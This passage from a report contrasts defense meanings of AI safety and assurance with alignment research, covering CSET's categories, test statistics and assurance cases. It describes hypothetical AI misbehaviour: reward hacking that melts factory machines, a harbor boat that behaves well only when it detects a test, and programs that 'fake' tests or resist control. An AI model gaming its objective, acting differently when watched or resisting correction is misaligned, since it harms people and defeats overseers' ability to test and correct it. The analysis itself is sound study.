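Rudner and Toner described three partial remedies. A system can learn by imitating people, but only for tasks that people can demonstrate. It can also learn from people's judgments. A simulated robot, for example, learned to do a backflip after people repeatedly compared two videos and chose the better attempt. Finally, designers can have a system treat its objective as evidence of what they want, not as a definitive statement of it, which makes the system more cautious in unfamiliar situations. None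 of these methods guarantees that a system will do what its designers intended, and in 2021 all were hard to apply or too expensive for many uses.

Specification is the part of CSET's scheme closest to alignment. DeepMind's researchers had already connected the two terms in November 2018, when their paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learning users' intentions from data to avoid specification problems. Rudner and Toner also used "aligned" in the researchers' sense when they wrote of an objective "fully aligned with the human designer's desires".

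**Assurance.** In the overview, CSET described assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. The March brief presents interpretability, the study of how to understand a model's decisions, as the means to this end. Rudner and Toner compared three kinds of software. A simple autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so an investigator can see which rule caused which action. A linear model might predict a salary as

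salary = a × (age) + b × (years of schooling),

where a and b are numbers learned from data. Anyone can read from b how much the model adds for another year of school. A deep neural network may have billions of such numbers, each connected to many others. Engineers can look at every one of them and still not know why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

One popular tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. In one published example, the map showed that a model recognised a sailboat partly from the sea around it, so the model might fail to recognise a sailboat on a trailer. But a saliency map does not show what would have changed the answer, or whether the model is accurate, fair or reliable. Rudner and Toner advised using simpler models where possible until better methods existed.

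CSET uses "assurance" to mean understanding a system, whereas the defense meaning is justified confidence in it. A tester may have excellent evidence that a driverless truck stops for pedestrians without knowing how its network recognises them, and an engineer may understand the truck's software perfectly and conclude that it is dangerous. In aerospace engineering, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adopts CSET's definition of AI safety and its three categories, and treats assurance as analogous to interpretability. It adds other considerations because the three categories "are not sufficient" for teams of people and machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which is much closer to the defense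 meaning.

### *AI Accidents*

In July 2021, between the briefs on interpretability and specification, CSET published *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which used more dramatic examples. Its fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents, showed how existing or near-future AI could cause disasters. The report also widened the meaning of assurance failure to cover any case in which people cannot adequately monitor or control a system during operation, whether because it is hard to understand or for some other reason.

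**Robustness.** US Strategic Command has a missile defense system called Global Eye, which can launch interceptors on its own when it detects an attack with high confidence. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. The software misidentifies the glare as a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

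The software's mistake is an ordinary case of distribution shift. It becomes a catastrophe because nobody has to approve the launch and because the Chinese commanders then make a mistake of their own. Arnold and Toner based the story partly on the USS Vincennes, one of Lewis's cases, and partly on a computer's false alarm that could have started a nuclear war if one man had not stopped it. Global Eye's operators have no chance to intervene. More varied training data might have prevented the false alarm, but so might a rule requiring an officer to confirm the attack.

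**Specification failure in a chip factory.** A manufacturer installs software called Optimizr, which takes general goals from managers and works out how to achieve them by running thousands of simulations a minute. The managers tell it to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". Optimizr sends strange commands to six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and they overheat and melt. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it has no unplanned outages, and the company goes bankrupt.

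This is reward hacking in its simplest form, since the software achieves a perfect score by making the task impossible. A person would have known that the managers wanted the line to run. The scenario is less convincing as engineering, because Arnold and Toner do not explain how the simulations could have revealed the mechanical flaw that the commands exploit. Nobody knew about the flaw, though the plant's schematics might have contained the necessary clue.

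The example of an assurance failure is Routr, a system that New York's hospitals use during a bad flu season to send ambulances where there is room. It works so well that hospitals have beds to spare. On 1 January it begins sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and some die in the traffic outside. Dispatchers notice the pattern but do nothing. They "just figured the AI knew what it was doing", as one of them explains, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

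The dispatchers could see what Routr was doing and still did not stop it, much as the volunteers in the Georgia Tech experiment followed a robot that had already led them astray. Some other fault must have made Routr change its behavior at New Year, and the assurance failure let the harm continue. Assurance differs from the other two categories because it concerns whether people can catch an error, whatever its cause. In another scenario, an airliner's autopilot reacts to a faulty instrument. The pilots try to intervene, but the autopilot's stabilisation feature weakens their corrections, and the plane crashes into a hotel.

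Arnold and Toner expected serious accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- Competitive pressure leads organisations to use faulty systems or cut corners on testing. Their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, had no machine learning, but Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with an Airbus aircraft, and two of the planes crashed.
- Complexity allows an error in one component to spread through others in ways that are hard to trace.
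- Speed leaves people no time to intervene.
- Untrained or distracted users trust a system too much or fail to recognise that it has gone wrong.
- Widespread use of a single model repeats its errors, so that one flaw in an image recognition program could make any car in a fleet crash.

These conditions mostly describe how people use a system. They bring back operator training and integration, which the *Key Concepts* overview had set aside. They would have been familiar to Lewis. Competitive pressure is also hard for a military to avoid, as Hegseth's demand for speed in January 2026 shows.

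The report makes four recommendations to policymakers:

- Share information about AI accidents and near misses, as aviation does. The government could offer companies confidentiality, or make it compulsory to disclose some kinds of incident.
- Invest in AI safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI.
- Invest in standards and testing. Congress would pay for a National AI Testbed, where public and private developers could try their systems on standard data and in standard environments.
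- Work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same risk of accidents.

Arnold and Toner observed that there was "no commonly accepted definition of safe AI" and no standard test of accident risk. They suggested only civilian agencies for this work, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Food and Drug Administration. They recommended no task specifically for the Defense Department, although two of their scenarios involved American weapons or targeting.

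Toner applied the scheme to the armed forces in an interview with Tadjdeh for the defense column *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*. She said the military faced both a higher chance of failure and higher stakes. All three kinds of failure mattered to the military, she said, but robustness was a top concern. The Pentagon was already funding work on robustness through programs such as GARD.

### General AI and catastrophic risk

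CSET's main texts on the three categories, including the briefs on interpretability and specification and the body of *AI Accidents*, do not discuss general AI. *AI Accidents* does warn that errors in complex systems could have "possibly catastrophic results", and the phantom missile scenario ends with two nuclear powers shooting at each other. But these disasters come from flawed systems in dangerous jobs and do not require a machine more capable than its operators.

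Rudner and Toner came closer to the researchers' concern at the end of their brief on specification. They expected wrong objectives to do little damage while machine learning performed "narrow, well-defined tasks", but more damage as advanced systems took on complex work. They wrote that machine learning would suit only narrow, tightly controlled settings until researchers found better ways to convey intentions to it. Companies and the Defense Department have since adopted general-purpose models for a wide range of work, so machine learning is no longer limited to the narrow tasks that made wrong objectives seem a minor danger in 2021.

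CSET's version put much less emphasis on the possibility that a system might work against its overseers. One of DeepMind's test worlds represents a supervisor who is sometimes absent, and Leike and colleagues warned that a capable program could "fake" its way through tests and behave differently in use. They compared this to diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Rudner and Toner also worried that tests would miss failures, but for other reasons, such as rare conditions or slow effects. Arnold and Toner mentioned in one sentence that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it had learned. Their example was the airliner, whose engineers had deliberately designed the feature that overrode the pilots. A policymaker could therefore learn from CSET that a system may pursue the wrong objective, but would find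 little to suggest that it might hide this during testing.

### Counting the research

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (February 2022), Toner and Acharya tried to measure how much work the field was producing. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. They replaced two of DeepMind's categories with kinds of research that were easier to find, using interpretability in place of assurance and reward learning in place of specification. In reward learning, a system infers what its objective should be, often from people's behavior or feedback.

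Toner and Acharya took their categories and keywords from three documents: DeepMind's 2018 post, a list of research topics from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of research on the safety of general AI. The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then checked a random sample of papers from each and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40 percent were relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

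| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79 to 96 percent |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79 to 86 percent |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62 to 81 percent |

Each estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points. The figures for reward learning are less certain, because the main text gives 81 percent for one cluster and the appendix gives 56. Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit with AI safety, since many researchers in the area just wanted robots to respond better to individual users.

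The map contained over 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, so the eight clusters made up about 0.8 percent of the total. Toner and Acharya concluded that less than 1 percent of all AI research may concern safety. The figure is rough because it includes some papers in the eight clusters that had nothing to do with safety and leaves out relevant papers in other clusters.

Robustness research had grown fastest. Its clusters held almost no papers before 2014 and expanded rapidly from about 2017, above all in the United States and China. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, and Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems. Their method may have exaggerated the imbalance. They used "adversarial example" as a keyword but left out "distributional shift" because it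 is common in many other areas of machine learning. The United States also led in interpretability research, with the European Union a close second, possibly because EU privacy law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

The study's search terms included "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "AI alignment", and an appendix describes a "bonus cluster" of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. About 41 percent of these papers were relevant to AI safety. Toner and Acharya left the cluster out of their total of 15,197 papers because it was not mainly technical and fewer than half its papers were about AI. This excluded *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the cluster's second most cited work, which had set much of the field's technical agenda.

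## Assurance: evidence that a system can be relied on

CSET used "assurance" to mean that people could understand and control a system. The Defense Department settled on justified confidence that a system will do what its users require, which is closer to the meaning Congress had given "software assurance". *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott 2022), an August briefing by the CDAO's chief of testing, expressed this as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence".

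Evidence includes test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them to a conclusion about the system in use. Suppose a drone's software labels 97 of 100 vehicles correctly in a test. To predict from this result how the software will do on next month's flights, a commander also needs a good reason to believe those flights will resemble the test.

### From a test team to an assurance directorate

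The intelligence agencies used the term "AI assurance" before the JAIC did. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence explained it in the agencies' 2019 strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, under the heading "Secure and Maintain Competitive Advantage". Agencies were to collect training data from the places where a system would work, and to compensate for the lack of security in software that scientists had written for research. They were also to monitor performance continuously and choose their measures of success before starting a project. They feared that an adversary might deceive a model, or that the world might change until the model no longer fitted it. Either failure would usually lead to a wrong intelligence report, and only indirectly to a mishap of the kind the 2012 safety standard covers. The Office also listed assurance among the subjects in which companies had little incentive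 to invest.

The JAIC started with testing. In May 2020 it introduced its Test, Evaluation and Assessment team under Jane Pinelis, a statistician (JAIC 2020). According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, she had been the first test director of Project Maven. Her team tested the JAIC's AI products, informed commanders of the risks and tried to make "unintended consequences" less likely. It had recently bought software to measure the accuracy of companies' models for a logistics project.

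The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise the government, made "justified confidence" a common phrase. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of one chapter of its 2021 final report, traces the phrase to an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and requires stronger grounds as dependence on a system increases. NSCAI concluded that the Department's existing testing methods could not provide such grounds for AI and that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". It worried partly that operators would not use systems that routinely failed and that Congress would not fund them. It left officials to decide in each case "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence".

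In January 2022 the JAIC made Pinelis its first chief of AI assurance. She had announced a month earlier that she was leaving as head of testing, and she took the new post part-time while working at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. According to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'*, she would supervise the heads of testing and of responsible AI once the JAIC had hired them. A spokeswoman said that the JAIC had combined testing and responsible AI so that a "robust assurance process" would put its ethical principles into practice. Pinelis added that soldiers, acquisition officials and allies each need different evidence before they trust a system, and that the case for trusting one could draw on mathematical and qualitative reasoning as well as test results.

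The CDAO kept this arrangement when it absorbed the JAIC, and Pinelis became chief of its AI Assurance Directorate. In June she said that "no system will ever be perfect" but that any technology given to soldiers had to be "an asset and not a liability", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022). The CDAO's July fact sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), warned that no "magic" numbers would prove a system responsible and that programs would have to combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case.

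### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

Much of the reasoning behind the CDAO's approach came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Department. In May 2019, IDA analyst David Tate concluded in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the usual sequence of tests could not possibly cover everything that an autonomous machine's dependability rests on. That includes how the machine interprets its sensors, weighs its goals and chooses what to do, and the machine may keep changing its own logic after delivery.

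That October, Tate (2019) proposed in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* to work backward from the finished assurance case. He started with the properties the case should have, then asked which arguments would establish them, what evidence those arguments needed, what measurements would supply it, and what instruments could take the measurements. An engineer who follows this order might learn, while there is still time to install a recorder, that a drone has to record what its software detected at each moment.

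IDA followed this with a two-part "roadmap to assurance" for testers. The first part, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), covered how to assess whether autonomous systems are effective. Elliott's 2022 list of frameworks for CDAO testers included "Trustworthy Autonomy – System Effectiveness", so the roadmap had apparently entered the Department's guidance.

The clearest definitions are in a later IDA paper. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, called a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

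- used correctly, it dependably does its job well;
- used correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable;
- the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

The last condition excludes some machines that work perfectly. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of inactivity cannot be trustworthy, because people are bad at this. Tate also cited an earlier generation of software for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without improving detection.

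By Tate's definition, a system is assured when the responsible authority has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in a specified context. A machine can therefore be trustworthy but not assured, if nobody has the evidence to show that it is trustworthy. He compared this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could hold. People may also trust an untrustworthy machine, as the volunteers in Georgia Tech's smoke-filled hallway did.

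Tate objected to the popular idea that engineers could "build in" trust, because different people need different things. A commander needs assurance, while an operator needs to know when to rely on the machine, which depends on training and the design of the controls as well as on test results. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service, it announced that its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was of no use to a regulator.

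In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt Tate's definitions. The committee observed that aircrews usually trust new hardware from the start because Air Force testers have a 70-year record of reliable work. No such record existed for AI. The committee expected users to gain confidence gradually, as success in low-risk tasks made them more confident about high-risk ones. People may behave this way, but their confidence is justified only if the tasks are alike. The ambulance dispatchers in CSET's Routr scenario had gained their confidence in the same way.

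These accounts use "assurance" in slightly different ways. The international standard uses it for the grounds for confidence, Tate for the status of a system that an authority has approved, and the National Academies' committee for the process of evaluating and monitoring a system. The last sense is the loosest, because a program could complete the process and learn that its system is unsafe.

### An assurance case for an image-recognition aid

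The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a Defense Department body, defines an assurance case as a structured set of arguments, supported by evidence, to show that certain claims are true.

The Army wants software that labels the vehicles in drone pictures, to help an analyst decide which ones to follow. The most dangerous error the software is likely to make is labeling an ambulance as a military truck.

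**Claim.** When a trained analyst uses the software, fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances will appear in her report as military trucks.

**Setting.** The claim applies to one type of camera, over desert, in daylight and clear weather, against an enemy who does not have a copy of the model. No test could support the claim without these limits.

**Sub-claims, evidence and remaining doubt.** The first three sub-claims in the table correspond to Tate's conditions for trustworthiness, and the last is about the setting.

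| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds at least 95 percent of military trucks | It found 980 of 1,000 in pictures that engineers had kept out of its training | All the pictures came from two test ranges |
| It labels fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances as trucks | It made no such error in 300 pictures, each of a different ambulance | The ambulances were clean, and those near a battle may be muddy |
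| Analysts correct at least 9 in 10 of these errors | They corrected 190 of 200 errors that testers had planted | They knew it was an exercise and may have been more alert than usual |
| The software warns the analyst when conditions fall outside the setting | It gave a warning for 295 of 300 pictures taken at dusk or in dust | An enemy could design a disguise that sets off no warning |

The argument joins the second and third sub-claims. If the software mislabels fewer than 1 ambulance in 100, and analysts miss no more than 1 of these errors in 10, fewer than 1 in 1,000 will reach the report:

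0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

This calculation assumes that analysts catch the software's own errors as often as the planted ones. They may not, because mud that causes the software to misidentify an ambulance could also mislead a person. If analysts caught only half of the software's own errors, the figure would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Anyone who writes out the argument has to state this assumption, which a list of test scores would not show, and a reviewer can then ask for a test with muddy ambulances.

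Without the sub-claim about finding trucks, software that never labelled anything as a truck would pass.

Ordinary requirements tend to cover only the intended job, here finding trucks. In 2023 a speaker at a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference quoted another engineering standard, which recommends building assurance around claims so that engineers also consider unintended behavior and outcomes. The responsible official can then accept the remaining doubt, pay for more evidence or limit where the system is used. The analyst needs only part of the assurance case, especially the warning about dusk and dust.

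### What 300 clean trials can support

The case relied on 300 pictures without an error to support a rate below 1 in 100. Let p be the probability that the software mislabels an ambulance, and n the number of independent trials. The probability of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound on p by asking how large p could be before a clean result became a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

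(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials with no errors, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1 percent, but not that it is zero. A single error in the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent.

The number of trials needed grows quickly as the claimed error rate falls. To support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need 3,000 trials without an error. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, the lowest band of the Department's risk grid, they need 3 million. The strictest safety integrity level that Lohn described allows one failure in 100 million hours of continuous use. Showing that a system meets it by testing alone would require 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine.

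The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the same mix of conditions as the system will meet in use. Both assumptions are easy to break. A video of one parked ambulance amounts to little more than a single trial, even if it has 300 frames, and 300 clean ambulances in a desert provide almost no evidence about ambulances in snow. Retraining the model in effect creates a new system, so testers have to start counting again unless they can argue that the old results still apply.

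More sophisticated statistics have similar limits. At a workshop on AI for the Army in September 2022, the computer scientist Aaron Roth described conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For a blurred photograph of a small animal, the set might be squirrel, weasel and muskrat. The sets are wide enough to contain the right answer for, say, 95 percent of inputs. Roth explained that this figure is an average (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence*, 2023), so if only 4 percent of a drone's pictures were taken at night, the guarantee could hold even if the sets for all the night pictures left out the right answer. The basic technique also fails when new data differ from the old, although Roth presented newer methods that cope better with such changes and give separate guarantees for chosen groups of inputs.

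Another traditional measure of testing is code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. In ordinary software, low coverage means some instructions have never been tested. A neural network, however, runs much the same instructions for every picture. Panelists at a Computing Research Association (CRA) workshop on assured autonomy pointed out that one test could therefore satisfy the coverage rule used in aviation while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies pictures correctly.

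Assurance cases let engineers add other kinds of support, although these limits remain. A mathematical proof can cover every input of a certain type, and a simulation can include snow. A design that makes errors less harmful also reduces how much engineers have to prove through testing. Elliott wrote that testers could try only a fraction of the situations a system might meet, and wanted "graceful" failures, many small tests before fielding, and monitoring afterwards. Each kind of support depends on its own assumptions, such as how closely the simulated snow resembles real snow. In February 2024, the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* still asked "how much test is enough?"

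### Safety as one part of assurance

CSET treats assurance as one of the three parts of AI safety, along with robustness and specification. The CDAO instead treats safety as one of the things an assurance case has to show, together with effectiveness, cybersecurity and responsible use. The National Academies' committee also placed safety under assurance, describing AI assurance as ensuring "the reliability, effectiveness, robustness, and safety of AI systems".

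The difference could easily mislead an official with a budget for "assurance". Under CSET's definition, she would pay for research on interpreting neural networks, but under the CDAO's she would mostly pay for test data, test ranges and people to run them.

Treating safety as part of assurance makes its trade-offs with other qualities easier to see. Tate observed that engineers had traditionally left safety, security and performance to separate specialists, which works for toasters and telephones. In an autonomous machine, these qualities affect one another. If engineers raise the threshold at which the drone's software labels something a truck, the drone will endanger fewer ambulances but miss more trucks. The person who has to choose can see both effects in a single assurance case.

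The disadvantage is that the list can omit safety. Elliott's framework for testing an AI model within a larger system covered functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. In June 2022 Pinelis named technical performance, effectiveness, suitability, survivability and the responsible AI principles. Neither list mentions safety, though testers can examine it under several of these headings. The National Academies' committee also left it out when it recommended that the Air Force adopt a definition of AI assurance that considers whether a system is trustworthy, explainable, ethical and fair. Alka Patel, the JAIC's former chief of responsible AI, had said at the same event as Pinelis that privacy and safety "need to be elevated in these conversations".

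System safety continued as a separate discipline. In 2023, the committee expected a new edition of the Department's safety standard to include a section on AI, with its own criticality index.

### The paperwork objection

An assurance case can become a document that people write only because the rules require it. The people writing it usually want their system approved, so they look for evidence in its favor, and reviewers may check only what is on the page. Every statement in the case for the drone software could be true even if the software often mistakes school buses for military trucks, because the case doesn't cover school buses.

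The objection comes from people who know safety engineering well. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such cases to judge very capable AI, and credits the objection to Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice the gaps. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his 2009 review of the crash of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft. He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

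The CDAO's approach carried some of this danger. The office wanted testers with no expertise in AI to produce most of a test plan from frameworks and guides, and experts to review and refine it. This was a sensible use of scarce experts, but a tester who fills in a template is unlikely to think of a hazard that the template omits.

Clymer and colleagues kept the safety case and proposed putting the system "on trial". A separate team of experts would write a risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous, and the evaluators would read both before deciding whether to approve it. Auditors would then keep checking whether the original arguments still held, and withdraw approval if they did not. In the drone software example, the opposing team would have to think of the school buses. JFAC's definition already allows for a risk case, since it includes reasoning "for or against" a position.

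This answers the objection well if the opposing team is independent and skilled enough to find what the writers of the case missed. A written case also gives critics specific claims to challenge, unlike a general assurance that testing went well. But the remedy requires more expert reviewers, and the number at the Department had fallen by 2026.

### The assurance office and the testers by 2026

Pinelis left the CDAO for a full role at the Applied Physics Laboratory. In February 2024 her former office still described its mission in almost the same words, and it was building shared tools for testing image-recognition models. Her post had combined assurance and responsible AI, but the CDAO had separated them by February 2025. Its organization chart (CDAO, 2025) places assurance under a deputy for acquisition and responsible AI under a deputy for policy.

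That spring many senior staff left the CDAO, including the acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. The Department had not publicly named a replacement when DefenseScoop published *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

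In 2026 the CDAO's public list of leaders included no post for assurance, though lower-level staff may still do assurance work. On its web page *Organization*, the CDAO promises systems that are "secure and responsible", but puts speed first and speaks of "taking calculated risks". In 2022 Elliott argued that the Department did not need to be the fastest and should develop AI "fast enough and better".

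The term and the method outlasted the directorate. In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published recommendations for "DoD AI assurance" (CNAS 2025). That September the Department of Defense's guide for testers, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommended assurance case arguments. It also warned that nobody knows how "black box" software will perform in situations that haven't been tested.

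The larger cuts were to the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests of weapons, whether or not the weapons use AI. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function not required by law. He wrote in his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that such functions were slowing the delivery of weapons. An official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff.

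Former officials disagreed with the most alarming interpretations. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), they said that the services would get poorer second opinions on their weapons, but that safety might not suffer because the services would still do the testing themselves. The reply to the paperwork objection nevertheless depends on second opinions.

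GAO examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 173 weapons programs on its oversight list in 2025. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that they thought soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract had also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office relied on a data repository managed by IDA, and GAO asked whether the Department should have its own.

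## How the defense sense differed from the alignment sense

Tests justify confidence in a system only if they measure the right thing and the system behaves the same way in use. Defense writers knew that either condition could fail, and they usually proposed better requirements or more realistic trials. Alignment researchers doubted these would be enough for very capable systems. They expected such systems to pursue badly stated goals with great skill, and perhaps to behave differently when people were checking them.

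### Four failures at one port

Suppose that armed, uncrewed boats guard a naval harbor, as in the case adapted from Lewis's plan, and that one of them sinks a fishing vessel. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Glare. Low sun on the water distorts the camera image, and the recognition software labels the vessel an attacker.
- Disguise. An enemy has studied a stolen copy of the software and painted the vessel's roof with a pattern that the software labels hostile.
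- A bad objective. The software correctly labels the vessel as a fishing boat. But the program that decides when to fire learned from a reward for every approaching craft it stopped, so it fires anyway.
- Good behavior only in tests. The engineers noticed the bad objective and penalised the program for firing on friendly craft. They did this only at the test range, where an orange safety launch was always present, and the program learned to hold fire when it could see an orange launch.

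The disguise resembles a scenario by Arnold and Toner in which insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting aid, then paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on parked school buses. Analysts trust the aid's alerts and order strikes that kill 140 children.

The bad objective is a different kind of problem, because a better camera would not fix it. If 100 craft approach in a month, two of them are attackers, and the system earns 10 points for each craft it stops, then firing on everything earns 1,000 points and firing only on attackers earns 20. Amodei and colleagues wrote that maximising a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

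### Five questions

A system can malfunction, or it can competently pursue the wrong goal. Glare and disguise both make the software mislabel what its camera sees, but the boat with the bad objective has no fault of that kind. Defense engineers already had a concept for this, since Leveson had shown that a system can be unsafe even when every part meets its requirements, but writers on military AI seldom applied it to a machine's objective. Lewis came close when he warned that an AI system's output lacks context about what matters to the mission and what people find acceptable. He treated this as a reason for operators to limit their trust rather than as a fault in the objective.

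The second question is whether the requirements are already known. Lewis compared the Go program AlphaGo, which chose whatever moves made winning most likely, to troops whose commander orders them to take a hill and lets them work out how. The comparison leaves out a difference that alignment researchers consider essential. Troops know without being told that they should not shell the village on the way, while a program has only the objective it was given. Defense testers check requirements through validation. For example, a week of trials among real harbor traffic would expose a boat that fires on everything. Alignment researchers worry that people can never write down everything they want, so each correction may leave another gap for a capable system to find.

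Defense writing almost always placed the adversary outside the system. The disguise fits that description, while glare involves no adversary. The boat that behaves well only in tests is harder to classify. Nobody planted the flaw, and the program has no plan to deceive anyone, but its behavior defeats testing, its operators' main safeguard. Alignment researchers feared a stronger version, in which a system hides what it is doing because it understands that people will correct it if they find out.

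The two senses also differed in how bad the harm could be. In the Department's 2012 safety standard, the worst severity category begins at a single death, so an accident that killed one person and a nuclear war would receive the same rating. Defense writers took escalation seriously, and Lewis counted it as a safety failure, but they mostly assumed that someone would survive an accident, investigate it and fix the cause. Alignment researchers were concerned with harm that could not be undone, including the loss of people's ability to correct the machines. Missile engineers had faced a smaller version of this problem, because they could not accept even a first accident.

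Finally, good behavior in tests may not predict good behavior in use. By the rule for trials without an error, 3,000 friendly craft passing unharmed would show with 95 percent confidence that the boat fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000. But if an orange launch was present in every trial, the boat might still fire on every fishing vessel it meets in the harbor, where the launch is absent. Another 3,000 trials at the range would raise the testers' confidence without making their conclusion more accurate. They could solve this problem by leaving the launch at the dock, but they would have much more trouble with a system that could recognize a test from many small clues.

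The table lists the defense terms that apply to each case and what they leave out.

| Cause | Defense terms that catch it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | Reliability, robustness, distribution shift | Little, provided that someone tests at sunrise |
| Disguise | Adversarial example, cybersecurity, red team | A stable probability for the risk grid |
| Bad objective | Validation, hazard analysis, unintended engagement | How to write an objective that has no further gaps |
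| Good behavior only in tests | Distribution shift, operational testing, and hidden trigger if an enemy planted it | A system that responds to the fact of being tested |

The defense vocabulary therefore had a term for some part of every case. It was weakest when a system worked well but had learned to do the wrong thing.

### The dispute over "AI accidents"

People worried about advanced AI had debated whether to adopt language like the Pentagon's. Lee Sharkey's 2017 post *An intervention to shape policy dialogue* proposed talking about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. Sharkey thought "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction, and he noted that engineers talk about preventing car accidents, not about "car risk".

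Sharkey defined accidents as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016 and set no upper limit on their size. His examples ranged from a self-driving car crash, through a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner, to a machine that maximises paperclip production regardless of the consequences. He expected the term to be especially useful in governments and other hierarchies, where an official who mentions human extinction may face ridicule. A discussion of accidents of every size would include the largest ones unless someone excluded them.

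One commenter objected that the phrase sounded too narrowly technical, as if better programming could fix everything. A defender of the proposal pointed out that the 2016 definition covers "poor design", which includes much more than bugs. The commenter replied that "accidents are aberrations from normal system behavior", whereas the real worry was a system whose normal performance is destructive.

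The defender was right that a boat that fires on everything meets the definition of an accident, even if it does so every day, because Amodei and colleagues list a wrong objective function first among the causes of accidents. But the critic was right that people can take the word "accident" more narrowly. An engineer who had recognised the bad objective could enter it in the risk grid as a frequent and catastrophic hazard, but someone looking for aberrations will study glare and jamming, and may never question an objective that the boat fulfils perfectly. The critic also made the much stronger claim that any known specification would fail if an advanced AI followed it comprehensively, without arguing for it in the exchange.

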